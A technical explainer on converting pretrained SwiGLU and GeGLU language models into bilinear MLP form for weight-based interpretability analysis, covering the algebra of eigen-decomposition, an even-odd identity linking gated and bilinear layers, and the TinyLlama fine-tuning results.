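# Converting Pretrained Gated-MLP Language Models into Bilinear Form for Analysis

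## Gated and bilinear MLP layers, and the reason for converting one into the other

Bilinear conversion is a proposed technique in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. A researcher takes a pretrained language model, removes one nonlinear function from each of its multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, and retrains or refits the weights to make up for the change. Linear algebra can decompose the new layers exactly, but not the old ones. The researcher then studies the altered model, or surrogate, in place of the original, hoping that the findings hold for the original too.

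Most current language models are transformers, which represent each token (a word or a piece of one) as a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between positions in the text, and an MLP layer, which transforms the vector at each position separately. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, as Sharkey noted in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023).

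The older kind of MLP layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a fixed function to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The function was usually ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, or GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU. Each entry of the intermediate vector is called a hidden unit, and its value before the function is applied is called its pre-activation.

### Gated MLPs

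A gated MLP has two input projections instead of one:

MLP(x) = D[σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux]

Here ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The matrix G produces the gate branch, which passes through σ, and U produces the up branch, which does not. D projects the product of the two branches back to the model's vector size. In SwiGLU the gate function is SiLU, σ(z) = z · sigmoid(z). In GeGLU it is GELU, σ(z) = z · Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Both functions are close to z when z is large and positive and close to zero when z is large and negative, so the gate branch acts roughly like a soft switch on the up branch.

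The Swish function, z · sigmoid(βz), equals SiLU when β = 1 and approximates GELU when β = 1.702 (Pearce, Dooms and Rigg, 2024, *Weight-based Decomposition*). When β = 0, the sigmoid is always one half, so Swish becomes the linear function z/2.

Gated MLP layers came into use because they predict text better than ungated ones for the same parameter count and computation. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) trained a 12-layer encoder-decoder model with each of eight types of MLP layer. Gated layers have three weight matrices instead of two, so he cut their hidden units from 3,072 to 2,048 to keep parameters and computation equal. After 524,288 training steps, log-perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) was 1.677 for ReLU, 1.636 for SwiGLU and 1.633 for GeGLU. Shazeer offered no explanation for the gain.

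SwiGLU has since become the default. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists it for all the dense Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. *Prox* (2026) calls it the most widely adopted gated variant and cites its use in Llama 3 and Mistral, while *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) adds DeepSeek-V2 and Kimi K2. GeGLU is rarer, and Google's Gemma is the best-known model that uses it. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) compared the reference code of several open models with Llama's and listed the GeGLU gate as one of Gemma's differences.

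### Why the gate function blocks analysis from weights

Understanding a layer from its weights alone means being able to state how the features of any input determine the output. A feature here is a direction in the model's vector space that represents a recognisable property, such as "the current word is a negation". If the layer were linear, each feature would make a fixed contribution to the output, and these contributions would add up.

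An elementwise nonlinearity breaks that additivity, because the size and even the sign of a feature's contribution then depend on the rest of the input. For example, a feature might raise the pre-activation of a hidden unit's SiLU gate by 1. If nothing else is active, this raises the gate's value from 0 to 0.73. If other features have already brought the pre-activation to 1, it raises the value by 1.03, and if they have brought it to −3, it lowers the value by 0.10.

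Sharkey described the output of any elementwise function as the pre-activations multiplied by a "modifier" vector, whose entries are the ratios σ(z)/z. If the modifier followed simply from the input features, the layer would be easy to interpret. In a standard MLP, however, the only general way to obtain it is to run the input through the layer and divide, which relies on the computation we want to explain. Sharkey called the construction of features in such layers "non-decomposable". *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias* (2026) describes how ReLU divides the input space into regions with a separate linear rule in each, but a large layer has far too many regions to list. SiLU and GELU are curved, so they do not produce such linear regions.

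Interpretability researchers have therefore mostly worked from activations, the values a model produces on a sample of text. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites an activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of features. It can show which features are present but not how the MLP weights compute them, and its results depend on the text sample.

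### The bilinear layer

Deleting σ from the gated MLP leaves a bilinear layer:

MLP(x) = D[Gx ⊙ Ux]

Shazeer traced the bilinear layer to 2007 work on language models and included it in his comparison, where it scored 1.648, behind SwiGLU and GeGLU but ahead of ReLU. Sharkey later proposed it as a more analysable building block for language models. The layer is still nonlinear in x, since doubling the input quadruples the output, but multiplication is its only nonlinear step. Sharkey's modifier vector becomes Gx, a linear function of the input.

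Write gₖ and uₖ for the rows of G and U that belong to hidden unit k. The unit's value is

(gₖ·x)(uₖ·x) = Σᵢⱼ gₖᵢ uₖⱼ xᵢ xⱼ

which is a weighted sum over pairs of inputs. The weights bₖᵢⱼ = gₖᵢ uₖⱼ form a third-order tensor, a three-dimensional array with one axis for hidden units and two for inputs. Multiplying D into the tensor replaces the hidden-unit axis by an output axis. The array then lists how strongly every pair of inputs affects every output. The same holds after a change of coordinates: if x is a sum of features, the output is a sum over pairs of those features, with coefficients that follow from the weights. Biases fit in as well, by appending a constant 1 to the input.

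The full tensor is large (134 million entries for a model with 512-dimensional vectors), so researchers usually analyze one output direction at a time. For a direction r, such as the one that raises the probability of a given word, the output along r is xᵀMx. Here M = Σₖ cₖ gₖuₖᵀ, and cₖ is the dot product of r with the column of D that belongs to unit k.

Only the symmetric part of M has any effect. Like any square matrix, M is the sum of a symmetric part ½(M + Mᵀ) and an antisymmetric part ½(M − Mᵀ). In the antisymmetric part, the coefficient of xᵢxⱼ is the negative of the coefficient of xⱼxᵢ. Because xᵢxⱼ = xⱼxᵢ, these terms cancel for every input. The symmetric part, Q, is the interaction matrix for the direction r.

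A real symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λᵢ and a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors vᵢ of unit length. In that basis the output along r becomes

xᵀQx = Σᵢ λᵢ (vᵢ·x)²

Each eigenvector vᵢ contributes the squared projection of the input onto it, multiplied by its eigenvalue, and there are no cross terms. The magnitude of an eigenvalue indicates how much its eigenvector matters. Keeping only the few eigenvalues largest in magnitude, with their eigenvectors, gives the best approximation to Q of that rank. Because the projection is squared, an input pointing along vᵢ has the same effect as one pointing in the opposite direction.

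A layer with two inputs and one hidden unit is small enough to work through by hand. Let the gate row be (2, 1), the up row (1, 2) and the output weight 1. The input (1, 2) gives a gate value of 4 and an up value of 5, so the output is 20. The matrices are

M = [2 4; 1 2]  and  Q = [2 2.5; 2.5 2]

with a semicolon between rows. The off-diagonal entries 4 and 1 have averaged to 2.5, and the coefficient of x₁x₂ is 5 in both cases. The eigenvalues of Q are 4.5, with eigenvector (1, 1)/√2, and −0.5, with eigenvector (1, −1)/√2. On the input (1, 2) the squared projections are 4.5 and 0.5, and the output is 4.5 × 4.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 20, as before.

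A single hidden unit contributes at most one positive and one negative eigenvalue. With an output weight of 1, these are (g·u ± ‖g‖‖u‖)/2. The interaction matrices of real models sum thousands of such units, so whether a few eigenvectors dominate has to be measured.

### A circuit in a small bilinear model

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, looked for such structure in a 6-layer transformer of about 33 million parameters. They trained it with bilinear MLPs from the start on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories. To get meaningful directions, they trained sparse autoencoders around the MLP layers, then used each layer's weights to compute how input features interact to produce each output feature.

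One output feature in layer 4 responds to negations such as "not", "never" and "wasn't" and raises the probability of positive words such as "good" and "safe". Pearce and colleagues call it the not-good feature. Its largest interactions pair an input feature for negation with an input feature that raises the probability of negative words. Neither kind interacts much with itself. The layer therefore computes something close to a logical AND. When a negation and an expectation of a negative word occur together, the layer switches the expectation to a positive word.

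The eigenvalues fit this account. The product of two quantities s and n equals ¼(s + n)² − ¼(s − n)², so a pure AND of two perpendicular features has one positive and one negative eigenvalue of equal size. The interaction matrix of the not-good feature has two eigenvalues that stand out from the rest, 0.62 and −0.66. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. Adding a negation makes the positive contribution larger than the negative one.

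The combined output of these two eigenvectors has a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation across all inputs, and 0.76 on inputs where the feature is active. Squaring these correlations shows that the two eigenvectors explain roughly 44 per cent of the variance overall and 58 per cent on active inputs. Pearce and colleagues say that they cherry-picked this circuit.

The results were better in their broader survey of three bilinear language models with up to 335 million parameters. Two eigenvectors were enough for a correlation above 0.75 on most output features, counting only inputs where the feature was active. The result depends on the dictionary, though. Training one autoencoder design sixteen times as long raised the average correlation from 0.17 to 0.59 while barely changing the autoencoder's reconstruction error. The layer can be decomposed exactly without data, but the directions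 that make the decomposition useful still come from data. A single eigenvector also may not correspond to a single concept, because eigenvectors must be perpendicular even when the directions that represent concepts are not.

### Why convert, and what conversion leaves alone

None of this applies to Qwen3, Llama or Gemma as they stand. With SiLU back on the gate of the two-input example, the outputs at (1, 2) and (−1, −2) are 19.64 and 0.36. For any Q, xᵀQx takes the same value at both points, so no interaction matrix can reproduce that unit. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg wrote that their method "only works for bilinear MLPs".

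Developers could train new models with bilinear layers, and the loss in performance looks small where it has been measured. In a test by Pearce and colleagues on 6-layer TinyStories models, SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss in 6 per cent fewer passes over the data, but the two performed equally well for the same computing time. Sharkey pointed out in 2023, however, that the competitive results came from small models and that performance at larger scales was still an open question. More importantly, analysing a new bilinear model would not explain the gated models that people already use. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg therefore suggested fine-tuning existing models into bilinear ones and analysing the result, and they tried the fine-tuning step on TinyLlama, a SwiGLU model with 1.1 billion parameters. *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, a 2026 survey of the wider field by Tarasov,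 Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, identifies only a handful of very recent works that focus on multilinear structure in interpretability analysis.

Even a perfect conversion changes only the MLP layers. Attention still uses the softmax function to set how much each position draws on the others. When Sharkey wrote out a one-layer transformer with a bilinear MLP as an explicit formula, the formula still contained attention weights as factors that must be computed from the input. Mixture-of-experts models also keep the nonlinear step of selecting experts. The larger Qwen3 models, for example, activate 8 of 128 experts for each token.

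The converted model also keeps its normalisation. Qwen3 applies RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, before its layers, and the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) describes RMSNorm both before and after. RMSNorm has only a mild effect in front of a bilinear layer. The layer's output along r becomes xᵀQx divided by the mean square of x (with the norm's learned scales absorbed into Q), so the eigenvectors keep their relative weights on any given input and only the overall scale changes. Composing several layers is harder. A polynomial of polynomials is still a polynomial, a property that *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) cites in favour of polynomial methods, but the division and softmax between layers mean that the whole model is not a polynomial. Size would be an obstacle even without these operations. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg showed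 how to unfold a deep network made only of bilinear MLPs into a tree of eigenvectors, but the number of eigenvectors at the bottom of the tree grows as the vector size raised to the number of layers, reaching about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ for six layers of size 512. Conversion therefore gives an exact account of each MLP layer given its input, but not of the model from end to end.

### Three routes and two questions

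There are three ways to obtain the bilinear weights, which differ in what the surrogate is trained to match. Fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights and trains on next-token prediction while the gate function is removed, either at once or gradually. This objective does not penalise a surrogate that reaches good predictions by different means from the original. Distillation trains the surrogate to match the original's outputs, such as its next-token probabilities, and sometimes its intermediate activations as well. Direct fitting treats each layer separately, recording the input and output vectors of an original MLP layer and searching for the bilinear layer that best reproduces the mapping. This ties the surrogate most closely to the original layer by layer, but small errors in early layers change the inputs to all the later ones.

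However a surrogate was produced, it should be tested both for whether it preserves the original's behaviour and for whether findings about it hold for the original. Ordinary evaluation can settle whether it predicts text and performs tasks about as well as the original, and in the same way on the same inputs. Whether findings transfer is a separate question. Suppose an analyst converts a SwiGLU model and finds a negation circuit like the one in the TinyStories model, with two dominant eigenvalues in one layer. The original may flip sentiment in that same layer with the same features. It may instead do so in an attention layer or across several MLPs, with retraining having moved the computation to where a bilinear layer could carry it out. Both possibilities are compatible with identical predictions, so a low loss doesn't show which is true. Conversely, a surrogate that has lost some general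 ability may still contain the circuit under study in its original form.

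## What removing the gate's nonlinearity changes inside a layer

If we remove the gate function σ from a layer and keep the weights G, U and D fixed, we can derive the change in the layer's output on any given input using algebra alone. Retraining would have to make up for this change.

### From SiLU to a straight line

Lowering the parameter β to 0 in Swish, z · sigmoid(βz), gradually removes the gate's nonlinearity. *Searching for Activation Functions* (Ramachandran, Zoph and Le, 2017) describes Swish as an interpolation between the linear function z/2, at β = 0, and ReLU, which it approaches as β grows and the sigmoid approaches a step function. SiLU is Swish with β = 1.

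Swish resembles GELU when β is somewhat above 1. Ramachandran and colleagues compared GELU to Swish with β = 1.4, while *Gaussian Error Linear Units (GELUs)* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which introduced GELU, gave β = 1.702. The second value fits better, with a largest error of about 0.02 rather than 0.07. Switching a GeGLU model to Swish with β = 1.702 therefore changes the gate's output only slightly, and β can then be lowered from there.

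Changing β is the same as rescaling the gate, because Swish with parameter β equals SiLU(βz)/β. A layer with β = 0.5 computes the same function as a SiLU layer with half the gate matrix and twice the down-projection. Lowering β towards zero therefore shrinks every gate pre-activation towards zero, where SiLU is nearly linear.

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg call the β = 0 case "linear", and Pearce and colleagues later call it "simply linear". Both descriptions leave out a factor of one half. Shazeer's bilinear layer, B(x) = D[Gx ⊙ Ux], multiplies the up branch by Gx. The β = 0 layer multiplies it by Gx/2, so with the same weights it outputs B(x)/2. The factor doesn't affect what the layer can express, because we can absorb it by halving D once. This halves every interaction matrix and its eigenvalues but leaves the eigenvectors unchanged.

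The factor does matter when someone deletes the gate function from a pretrained model in a single step, because each MLP layer then starts out with twice the output it would have at β = 0 unless they also halve D.

### The bilinear layer is the even part of the original

SiLU splits into a straight line and a remainder. Start from

tanh(z/2) = (1 − e⁻ᶻ)/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Adding 1 to both sides gives 2/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is twice the sigmoid. The sigmoid is therefore ½ + ½ tanh(z/2), and multiplying by z gives

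SiLU(z) = z/2 + (z/2) tanh(z/2)

The first term is odd, meaning that it changes sign when z does. The second is a product of two odd functions, so it is even and has the same value at z and −z. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, use this split to recover a layer's weights from its outputs. *FESC* (2026), a paper on running models over encrypted data, states the same property as SiLU(−z) = SiLU(z) − z. Rearranged, it reads

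SiLU(z) − SiLU(−z) = z

Now take a whole SwiGLU layer without biases, f(x) = D[SiLU(Gx) ⊙ Ux], and reverse its input. Both branches change:

f(−x) = D[SiLU(−Gx) ⊙ (−Ux)] = −D[SiLU(−Gx) ⊙ Ux]

Adding the two outputs gives

f(x) + f(−x) = D[(SiLU(Gx) − SiLU(−Gx)) ⊙ Ux] = D[Gx ⊙ Ux] = B(x)

For every input x and every choice of weights, the outputs of the SwiGLU layer at x and −x add up to the output at x of the bilinear layer with the same weights.

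Any function is the sum of an even part, ½(f(x) + f(−x)), and an odd part, ½(f(x) − f(−x)). The even part of the SwiGLU layer is B(x)/2, which is exactly the layer at β = 0. Conversion at fixed weights keeps the even part and drops the odd part,

O(x) = ½ D[Gx ⊙ tanh(Gx/2) ⊙ Ux]

Odd terms in the gate function become even terms in the layer, and vice versa. For example, the gate's linear term is odd in z, but it contributes to the layer's even part because the up branch also changes sign when the input does.

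In the two-input example from the previous section, the unit with SiLU on its gate outputs 19.64 at (1, 2) and 0.36 at (−1, −2), while the bilinear unit outputs 20 at both points. The β = 0 unit outputs 10 at both, so conversion from SiLU to β = 0 lowers the output by 9.64 at the first point and raises it by 9.64 at the second.

For intermediate values of β, the same derivation replaces tanh(Gx/2) with tanh(βGx/2) and changes nothing else. If the weights stayed fixed, a β schedule would gradually remove the odd part and leave the even part unchanged.

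The identity requires a layer without biases, and the Qwen, Llama and Gemma layers that Shi and Fu tested have none. A bias acts as a weight on an extra input fixed at 1, and negating the whole input would turn that 1 into −1, which never occurs. A layer with biases can still be converted to a bilinear one, but the result is no longer the even part of the original in x. The identity also holds for RMSNorm and the MLP taken together, because RMSNorm divides x and −x by the same number.

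### The same identity for GeGLU

GELU(z) is zΦ(z), and the normal distribution's symmetry gives Φ(z) + Φ(−z) = 1. Therefore

GELU(z) − GELU(−z) = zΦ(z) + zΦ(−z) = z

and the rest of the argument goes through unchanged. Any gate function of the form z · S(z) will do, as long as S(z) and S(−z) add up to 1. ReLU qualifies, and so does the tanh approximation of GELU that Gemma uses, as Shi and Fu point out. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) classifies the activation functions in a standard software library and lists both SiLU and GELU as "even-linear", meaning an even function plus a straight line, with slope ½ in both cases.

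A SwiGLU layer and a GeGLU layer with the same weights convert to the same bilinear layer, because they differ only in the gate's nonlinearity, which conversion removes.

### How much conversion drops

Near zero, tanh(z/2) is close to z/2, so SiLU(z) is approximately z/2 + z²/4. Multiplying by the up branch turns the first term into a quadratic function of the input and the second into a cubic one:

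O(x) ≈ ¼ D[Gx ⊙ Gx ⊙ Ux]

For GELU, the corresponding expansion is z/2 + 0.40z², so the dropped cubic term is about 1.6 times as large as for SiLU. When the gate pre-activations are small, halving the input divides the kept quadratic term by four and the dropped cubic term by eight.

For large pre-activations, tanh(z/2) is close to 1 or −1, so the dropped term (z/2) tanh(z/2) approaches |z|/2 and the dropped part also grows quadratically. For one hidden unit, the size of the dropped part relative to the kept part is tanh(|z|/2): 0.24 at z = 0.5, 0.46 at z = 1 and 0.91 at z = 3. This ratio approaches 1 but never reaches it. For a whole layer, the ratio has no upper bound, because the kept parts of different units can cancel while the dropped parts add up.

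The dropped part's share of a unit's typical output depends on how the unit's gate pre-activations are distributed. Hendrycks and Gimpel observed that inputs to hidden units tend to follow a normal distribution, at least in networks with batch normalisation. If a gate pre-activation is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and is independent of the up value, the dropped part accounts for about 30 per cent of the unit's mean squared output in a SwiGLU layer and 41 per cent in a GeGLU layer. Both figures rise towards 50 per cent as the standard deviation grows. Trained language models may not satisfy these assumptions, but the calculation suggests that the cubic approximation describes few real layers well. The dropped part is small only if most gate pre-activations stay well below 1 in absolute value.

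Replacing SiLU with a higher-degree polynomial instead of a straight line would keep more of SiLU's behavior. *FESC* uses such polynomials to make encrypted computation more efficient, and its simplest version adds a constant and a multiple of z² to the straight line. A gated layer with that gate function is still a polynomial in x, but it has cubic terms. Representing them requires a third-order tensor instead of a matrix, and the eigenvector decomposition that motivates conversion doesn't extend to such tensors.

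### A unit that cannot switch off

The table compares the gate functions with their common straight line at a few pre-activations.

| Gate pre-activation z | SiLU(z) | GELU(z) | z/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.346 | 0.25 |
| −0.5 | −0.189 | −0.154 | −0.25 |
| 3 | 2.858 | 2.996 | 1.5 |
| −3 | −0.142 | −0.004 | −1.5 |

SiLU and its replacement differ by 0.061 at a gate input of z = ±0.5 and by 1.358 at z = ±3. With an up value of 2, the SwiGLU unit outputs 5.72 at z = 3, while the converted unit outputs 3, about half as much. At z = −3, the SwiGLU unit outputs −0.28, close to zero, while the converted unit outputs −3.

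A strongly negative gate pre-activation switches a SwiGLU unit off, whatever the up value. A bilinear unit outputs zero only when one of its two pre-activations is exactly zero, and its output changes sign as either one crosses zero. Moving the gate pre-activation from 3 to −3 therefore nearly removes the unit's contribution in the original layer but reverses it in the converted one. A unit that originally added a vector only when a condition held can now subtract that vector when the condition fails. A bilinear layer can still implement the condition if a second unit cancels the first, but there is no reason to expect the original weights to provide this cancellation.

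Conversion also changes SiLU's small negative outputs for inputs just below zero. As z decreases from zero, SiLU falls to about −0.28 near z = −1.3 and then rises back towards zero. Ramachandran and colleagues thought this dip was important because a large share of the pre-activations in a trained image network fell between −5 and 0. Two papers suggest that it also matters in language models.

*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) studied "Wasserstein neurons" in a SiLU language model, which are hidden units whose values are distributed unusually far from a bell curve. Replacing SiLU with ReLU for positive pre-activations barely affected the model. But reversing the sign of the negative outputs in the top 2 per cent of these neurons raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss rose from about 1.9 to 7.7 nats per token.

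Unlike that experiment, conversion keeps the sign of the negative values and enlarges them, by a factor of 10.5 at z = −3. The experiment shows that the model depends on values that look negligible next to the positive ones, but it doesn't show how much damage enlarging them would do.

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes a SwiGLU unit that normally weakens the direction it detects, which relates to the word "again". In some contexts where "again" was only weakly present, Swish took a negative value and the unit strengthened the direction instead. Such reversals stay weak in a SwiGLU unit because Swish's negative values are small. In a bilinear unit, positive and negative gate pre-activations of the same size have equally strong effects, so the reversal could be as strong as the usual effect.

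### Dar's half-strength result

Retraining would be unnecessary if we could already tell what the SwiGLU layer does from the bilinear layer with the original weights. In the blog post *Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc.*, Guy Dar suggested that Pearce and colleagues' methods might work on SwiGLU without modification. He wrote the SwiGLU layer as its bilinear counterpart with each hidden unit multiplied by sigmoid(gₖ·x), which lies between 0 and 1. He stressed that he had tested none of the ideas in the post.

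Dar's supporting argument, in the *Appendix to "Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc."*, uses a quantity he calls strength. For a given output direction r, the strength of an input x is the size of the layer's output along r divided by the squared length of x. In the bilinear layer, strength depends only on the direction of x, and the strongest direction is the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in magnitude. Dar claims that a strong direction of the bilinear layer keeps at least half its strength in the SwiGLU layer.

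Dar's proof multiplies the input x by a number α and lets α go to infinity. Each unit's sigmoid then tends to 0 or 1, and to the opposite value for −αx. Each unit therefore remains active for only one of the two inputs, and the two partial sums add up to the bilinear output. At least one of them must be half the total or more. Dar noted that the proof requires input vectors of unlimited length, which most architectures rule out.

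The even-odd identity removes that restriction. Taking the component of f(x) + f(−x) = B(x) along r gives

r·f(x) + r·f(−x) = xᵀQx

for inputs of any length. If two numbers add up to a total, at least one of them has at least half its absolute value. So for every x,

max(|r·f(x)|, |r·f(−x)|) ≥ ½|xᵀQx|

Dividing by the squared length of x gives Dar's bound without the limit. The proof also no longer needs a special case for inputs perpendicular to a gate row, which Dar avoided by adding a small perturbation. For such an input, the gate pre-activation of that row's unit is zero, so the unit contributes nothing to either layer.

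For the two-input example, the top eigenvector points along (1, 1) and has eigenvalue 4.5. At the input (1, 1), both pre-activations are 3 and the bilinear output is 9. The SwiGLU unit outputs 8.57 there and 0.43 at (−1, −1). Dividing these two outputs by the squared input length, 2, gives 4.29 and 0.21, which add up to the eigenvalue of 4.5.

### Why the bound says little about real inputs

The bound guarantees half the strength for either x or −x, but it doesn't determine which. It is no use if the stronger input never occurs in practice. Suppose all real inputs to the example unit lay near (−1, −1). An analyst working from the bilinear weights would report a dominant eigenvector with eigenvalue 4.5, even though the SwiGLU unit produced almost no output on those inputs. The analyst could not detect the problem from the interaction matrix, because xᵀQx is the same for x and −x.

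This is a real possibility in language models. Sparse autoencoders usually describe an activation as a sum of features with non-negative coefficients, so −x would need a negative coefficient for every feature in x. In the previous section's negation circuit, the relevant input contains a negation and an expectation of a negative word, and reversing its sign gives an input that corresponds to no obvious text.

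SwiGLU may also have strong directions that the bilinear layer lacks, as Dar acknowledged. An extreme case takes only two hidden units. Give them the same up row u and the same output weight 1, but opposite gate rows g and −g. Their bilinear outputs cancel for every input, so the interaction matrix is zero. The SwiGLU outputs add up to

(SiLU(g·x) + SiLU(−g·x)) (u·x) = (g·x) tanh(g·x/2) (u·x)

which is about 8.15 when both pre-activations are 3. An analyst who decomposed the bilinear weights would find nothing there. Trained layers may contain no such exact pairs, but the example shows that the largest eigenvalue sets no upper limit on the strength of a SwiGLU direction.

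On inputs where |g·x| is large and roughly constant, this pair behaves like a linear map, with an output proportional to u·x. Linear responses are odd, so conversion drops them. Pearce and colleagues point out that bilinear layers without biases can represent only pairs of features, not single ones, and that adding biases supplies the missing linear terms. They haven't found the lack of linear terms to be a problem in real-world tasks. However, the language models they analysed were bilinear from the start, so they couldn't come to rely on odd functions during training, as a pretrained SwiGLU model could.

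The bound also covers only inputs that lie exactly along one direction. Eigenvector contributions add up without cross terms in a bilinear layer, but not in a SwiGLU layer. In the example, (−1, −2) is the sum of (−1.5, −1.5) and (0.5, −0.5), each of which lies along an eigenvector. The SwiGLU unit's outputs for these two inputs, 0.22 and −0.16, add up to 0.07, but its output for (−1, −2) is 0.36. Dar's result therefore supports using bilinear eigenvectors as candidate directions to test on the SwiGLU layer, but not treating them as a description of what that layer computes.

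### What retraining and depth add

These results apply to the original weights. Once training changes G, U and D, B(x)/2 is no longer the even part of the original layer, and no identity connects the new interaction matrices to the old function. The algebra cannot show whether retraining makes small corrections or reorganises the layer.

It does show that corrections are possible. A unit with a gate pre-activation that is almost always above 3 behaves nearly linearly in z, with slope 1 instead of ½. Doubling its column of D in the β = 0 layer cuts the gate error at z = 3 from 1.358 to 0.142. More generally, a quadratic function can imitate an odd one as long as inputs don't come in opposite pairs. Suppose all the inputs to a layer share a large common component m, so that x = m + y. The output along r is then

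xᵀQx = mᵀQm + 2mᵀQy + yᵀQy

and the middle term is linear in y. The common component acts like a bias and restores the linear responses that a bilinear layer otherwise lacks. A layer refitted to the original's actual inputs and outputs can exploit this, but how closely it can match them depends on the data.

Errors in early layers reach later layers, which may shrink or amplify them. The size of each layer's error on its own doesn't determine which happens.

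The even-odd split doesn't extend across blocks. A transformer block adds its MLP output to the vector it received, and the sum x + f(x) contains x, which is odd. The next layer therefore receives a mixture of even and odd parts, and its bilinear replacement combines them again. The converted model as a whole is not the even part of the original model in any useful sense, so measuring its loss requires running it on text.

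## Fine-tuning TinyLlama into a bilinear model

In June 2024, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg converted a pretrained SwiGLU model into a bilinear one and measured its loss on web text. In October 2024 they repeated the experiment with two more co-authors and a better control. Both times they used TinyLlama-1.1B, a model pretrained on 3 trillion tokens.

TinyLlama has 22 blocks, and its vectors have 2,048 entries. Each MLP layer has 5,632 hidden units, so its three weight matrices hold 34.6 million parameters. The 22 MLP layers hold 761 million in total, or 69 per cent of the model. Conversion keeps all these parameters but changes the function that each of the 123,904 hidden units computes.

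### Removing the gate function at once or gradually

For the June experiment, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg fine-tuned TinyLlama on FineWeb, a public collection of web text, using a single A40 GPU. They kept only texts of 384 to 512 tokens and trained on next-token prediction in batches of eight, with a constant learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. Each update covered at most 4,096 tokens, so a run of 105 million tokens took more than 25,000 updates. They described the procedure as standard fine-tuning, which normally updates every weight, so the attention layers could adapt along with the MLP layers.

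Two fine-tuning runs removed the nonlinearity in different ways. One set β to 0 before training, so every MLP layer started as the even part of the original layer. The other lowered β linearly from 1 to 0 over the course of training. Both runs used about 105 million tokens and converged to the same loss.

This tie is a little surprising. The first run made all its updates on a bilinear model but started from a damaged one, while the second started from the intact model and became fully bilinear only at the end. At a gate pre-activation of 3, the odd part of a hidden unit's output is initially 0.91 times as large as the even part. This ratio is still 0.64 halfway through the linear schedule, and it falls to 0.15 only after 90 per cent of the training. The second run therefore had little time to adjust to nearly bilinear layers.

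The result holds for one model, one learning rate and one training length. It doesn't rule out a schedule that does better than both, such as one that lowers β early and leaves most of the training for recovery.

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg then continued training from a checkpoint with β = 0, up to a total of 500 million tokens. They also fine-tuned the original TinyLlama on 105 million tokens of FineWeb without changing its gate. The table gives the losses in nats per token. The perplexities in the last column are the exponentials of the validation losses.

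| Model | FineWeb tokens | Training loss | Validation loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched TinyLlama | none | – | 2.559 | 12.9 |
| Bilinear surrogate | 105 million | 2.310 | 2.450 | 11.6 |
| Bilinear surrogate | 500 million | 2.222 | 2.354 | 10.5 |
| Fine-tuned control | 105 million | 2.199 | 2.294 | 9.9 |

### Why the untouched model is the wrong baseline

After fine-tuning on 105 million tokens, the surrogate's validation loss was 0.109 nats lower than that of the original TinyLlama without fine-tuning. Taken alone, this comparison suggests that removing the nonlinearity from every MLP layer improved the model.

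The improvement came from the new data. TinyLlama's pretraining text had a different distribution from FineWeb, a mismatch that Pearce, Dooms and Rigg called an oversight. (They name the pretraining data as RefinedWeb and StarCoder. The October paper names RedPajama instead of RefinedWeb, but neither mixture is FineWeb.) Collections of web text differ in topics, formatting and filtering, and a model adapts to such differences quickly. In the control, which kept TinyLlama's SiLU gates, this adaptation lowered the loss by 0.265 nats, from 2.559 to 2.294. The surrogate could adapt in the same way, but conversion offset part of the gain.

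The effect of conversion is therefore the loss gap between the surrogate and the control. After 105 million tokens each, the gap is 2.450 − 2.294 = 0.156 nats, which means the surrogate's perplexity is 17 per cent higher (e^0.156 ≈ 1.17). With the surrogate fine-tuned on 500 million tokens, the gap shrinks to 0.060 nats, or 6 per cent higher perplexity.

The smaller figure comes from a comparison in which the surrogate had seen almost five times as many FineWeb tokens as the control. Pearce, Dooms and Rigg reported that the control had plateaued at 105 million tokens, while the surrogate was still improving at 500 million. The comparison is fair if the control could not have improved further. However, a model that plateaus at a constant learning rate, with only eight texts in each batch, can often reach a lower loss if the learning rate is reduced towards the end of training. Training the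 control on 500 million tokens would have removed this doubt.

The surrogate's loss fell by 0.096 nats while the token count grew by a factor of 4.8, or about 0.043 nats per doubling. At that rate, it would match the control's loss of 2.294 after about 1.3 billion tokens. This is a rough estimate from two points, which aren't enough to tell whether the curve is flattening. Such curves usually flatten, so the surrogate could need many more tokens, and it might never match the control's loss if bilinear layers have a permanent disadvantage.

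The gap is smaller on training loss than on validation loss, at 0.111 nats after 105 million tokens and 0.023 after 500 million. All the fine-tuned models have a higher validation loss than training loss, but the difference is about 0.10 nats for the control and 0.13 to 0.14 for the surrogate. The paper does not explain why the surrogate's difference is larger. The choice of loss shifts the estimated gap by about 0.04 nats, which is more than half of the final validation gap. The table also gives only one run per row and no error bars.

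Even a perfect control only separates the effect of conversion from that of fine-tuning on FineWeb when measuring them. The surrogate still contains both, so someone who analyses it to learn about the original TinyLlama may find features that came from the FineWeb fine-tuning. Using a sample of the original pretraining data instead, where available, would reduce this problem.

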